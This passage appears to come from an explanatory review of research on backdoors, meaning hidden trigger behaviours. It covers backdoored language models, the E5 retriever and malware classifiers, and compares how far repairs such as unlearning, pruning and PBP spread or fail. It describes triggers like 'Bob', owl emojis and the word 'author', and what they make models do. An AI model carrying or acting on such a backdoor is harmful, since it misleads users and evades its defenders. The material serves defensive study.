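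On the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor hardly affected it. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to suppress indirectly, with average attack success rates near 100% after the researchers removed backdoors of other types.

In most of these models, the researchers had planted all the backdoors together. The test on Gaperon is closer to a real defence because the model's developers had put the French and German backdoors into its original training data, long before Bouger and colleagues added the others. Removing the lower-case backdoor they added weakened both of the original ones.

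### When removal spreads

Bouger and colleagues suggest that removal spreads when two backdoors require similar changes inside the model. For each component of the network, they measured how far a removal moved its activations on inputs with a given trigger. They then compared two removals, i and j, by adding up the differences:

distance = Σ over components of |shift_i − shift_j|

Suppose removing the French backdoor shifts two components by 0.6 and 0.1. If removing the German one shifts them by 0.5 and 0.1 on the same inputs, the distance between the two sets of shifts is 0.1. If removing "Bob" shifts them by 0.1 and 0.4, the distance from the French shifts is 0.8, so the French backdoor is more likely to survive the removal of "Bob" than the removal of the German backdoor.

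Across the six models, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR was roughly 0.7 to 0.95. ASR tended to stay high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The correlation is limited evidence of a cause, because a removal that suppresses the French backdoor for whatever reason will also make the model's response to the French trigger resemble that of a model trained to ignore it. The measure also compares only how far activations move, not in which direction. A defender couldn't use it to predict success because computing it requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

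The ablations used the larger Llama model and removed either the French or the positive-tone backdoor. Removal spread further when the learning rate was higher and when a larger percentage of training texts contained the trigger. Most of the gain from increasing that percentage came at low values.

The model may have learned only to ignore strings of three odd words, which would not help against other triggers. To test this, the researchers changed the positive-tone trigger to ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the positive-tone one, while removing the positive-tone backdoor had a noticeable effect on the French one. The test doesn't settle the question, because removing one of these backdoors had not strongly affected the other even before the trigger changed.

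Removing a backdoor changed scores on three standard language tests by less than a point in most cases. Planting one may lower scores more. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 74.7 to 70.0 during the planting stage, which the paper attributes to the extra training itself. A defender who plants a backdoor would have to accept some of that loss.

### A retriever that kept its original backdoor

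Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, got the opposite result with the retriever E5. E5 turns questions and documents into embeddings and finds the documents closest to each question, which an AI agent then uses to write an answer. The trigger, the word "author", made one backdoored model return documents of little relevance and another always return the same document.

The table shows F1 scores on HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several documents. F1 measures how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one. A successful repair would raise the score on triggered questions to about the same level as on clean ones.

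| Backdoor and repair | Clean questions | Triggered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant documents, no repair | 53.99 | 25.62 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 55.51 | 25.46 |
| 30% pruning, then fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 |
| Same document, no repair | 57.04 | 28.07 |
| Planted backdoor with many targets, then unlearning | 53.64 | 27.54 |
| Planted backdoor with one target, then unlearning | 55.96 | 25.99 |

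None of the repairs helped, although the researchers used 27,500 clean training examples and up to 30 epochs of fine-tuning. They also reported the version of each repaired model that scored best on triggered questions, which a defender without the trigger could not identify. The results on a second set of questions were similar.

The pruning test removed the 30% of weights closest to zero. It did not look for dormant neurons, so it says little about fine-pruning.

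The planted-backdoor repair follows BPO (Backdoor Purification via Overwriting), which Huang, Wang and colleagues designed for image classification. As Xu and colleagues describe it, BPO overwrites the suspect model with a backdoor that the defender controls, then unlearns that backdoor while shrinking the weights. Xu and colleagues used their own training settings for the retriever version, so its failure does not show that BPO fails on images.

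In the single-target version, the defender's trigger retrieved the planted document for all 512 training examples after planting and for none after unlearning. The repair had worked perfectly by the only measure available to a defender, but the original backdoor was still there.

### Why the results might differ

The most likely explanation is how closely the planted backdoor resembled the unknown one. Bouger and colleagues used the same form of trigger for nearly all their backdoors and planted most of them in a single training run. A model that learns to ignore one meaningless string could easily ignore another. But "author" is an ordinary word that the retriever needs to find the right documents, so learning to ignore a separate artificial trigger is unlikely to change how it treats "author".

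The planted behaviour may also matter. The retriever that always returned the same document resembles the language models that always produced the same sentence, whose backdoors also survived the removal of others. However, planting a backdoor with a single target document did not help either, so giving the two backdoors the same kind of output was not enough.

The order of planting could also matter, because a backdoor that the defender adds later may use different weights from the attacker's. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing a later backdoor weakened the original ones in Gaperon. The two studies also used different kinds of model, training objectives and amounts of data, and neither varied these separately. A defender who tries this repair should therefore not treat the disappearance of the planted backdoor as evidence that the original is gone.

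### Malware classifiers

Some repairs carry over more easily to models that process neither images nor text, as long as the model still outputs a class. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) repaired networks that classify programs as harmless or malicious from a list of their features. The attacker adds a trigger to malicious programs so that the network classifies them as harmless. One of the two attacks they studied works for any malware, while the other, Jigsaw Puzzle, works for only one malware family.

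When a classifier has only two classes, a repair that stops the trigger from working also restores the correct answer, because the only other label is the correct one.

The researchers removed neurons one at a time from a backdoored network and measured how much each removal weakened the backdoor. They then examined the 20% of neurons in each layer with the largest effect. The trigger changed the distribution of these neurons' activations, and the change grew from layer to layer. The same trigger made little difference in a clean network.

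This analysis requires the trigger, but the repair, Post-training Backdoor Purification (PBP), uses only clean data. The defender trains a noise model on clean examples, guided by batch normalisation statistics, and uses it to select suspicious neurons. The defender then fine-tunes the network but reverses the gradient for those neurons. This moves their weights in the direction that worsens clean performance, while the rest of the network learns to compensate. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning also trains in reverse, but on the whole network.

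Nguyen and colleagues report that 1% of the training data was enough to cut ASR from 100% to almost zero on collections of Windows and Android programs. The method may be hard to transfer to language models because most of them use a different kind of normalisation that does not store statistics about the training data.
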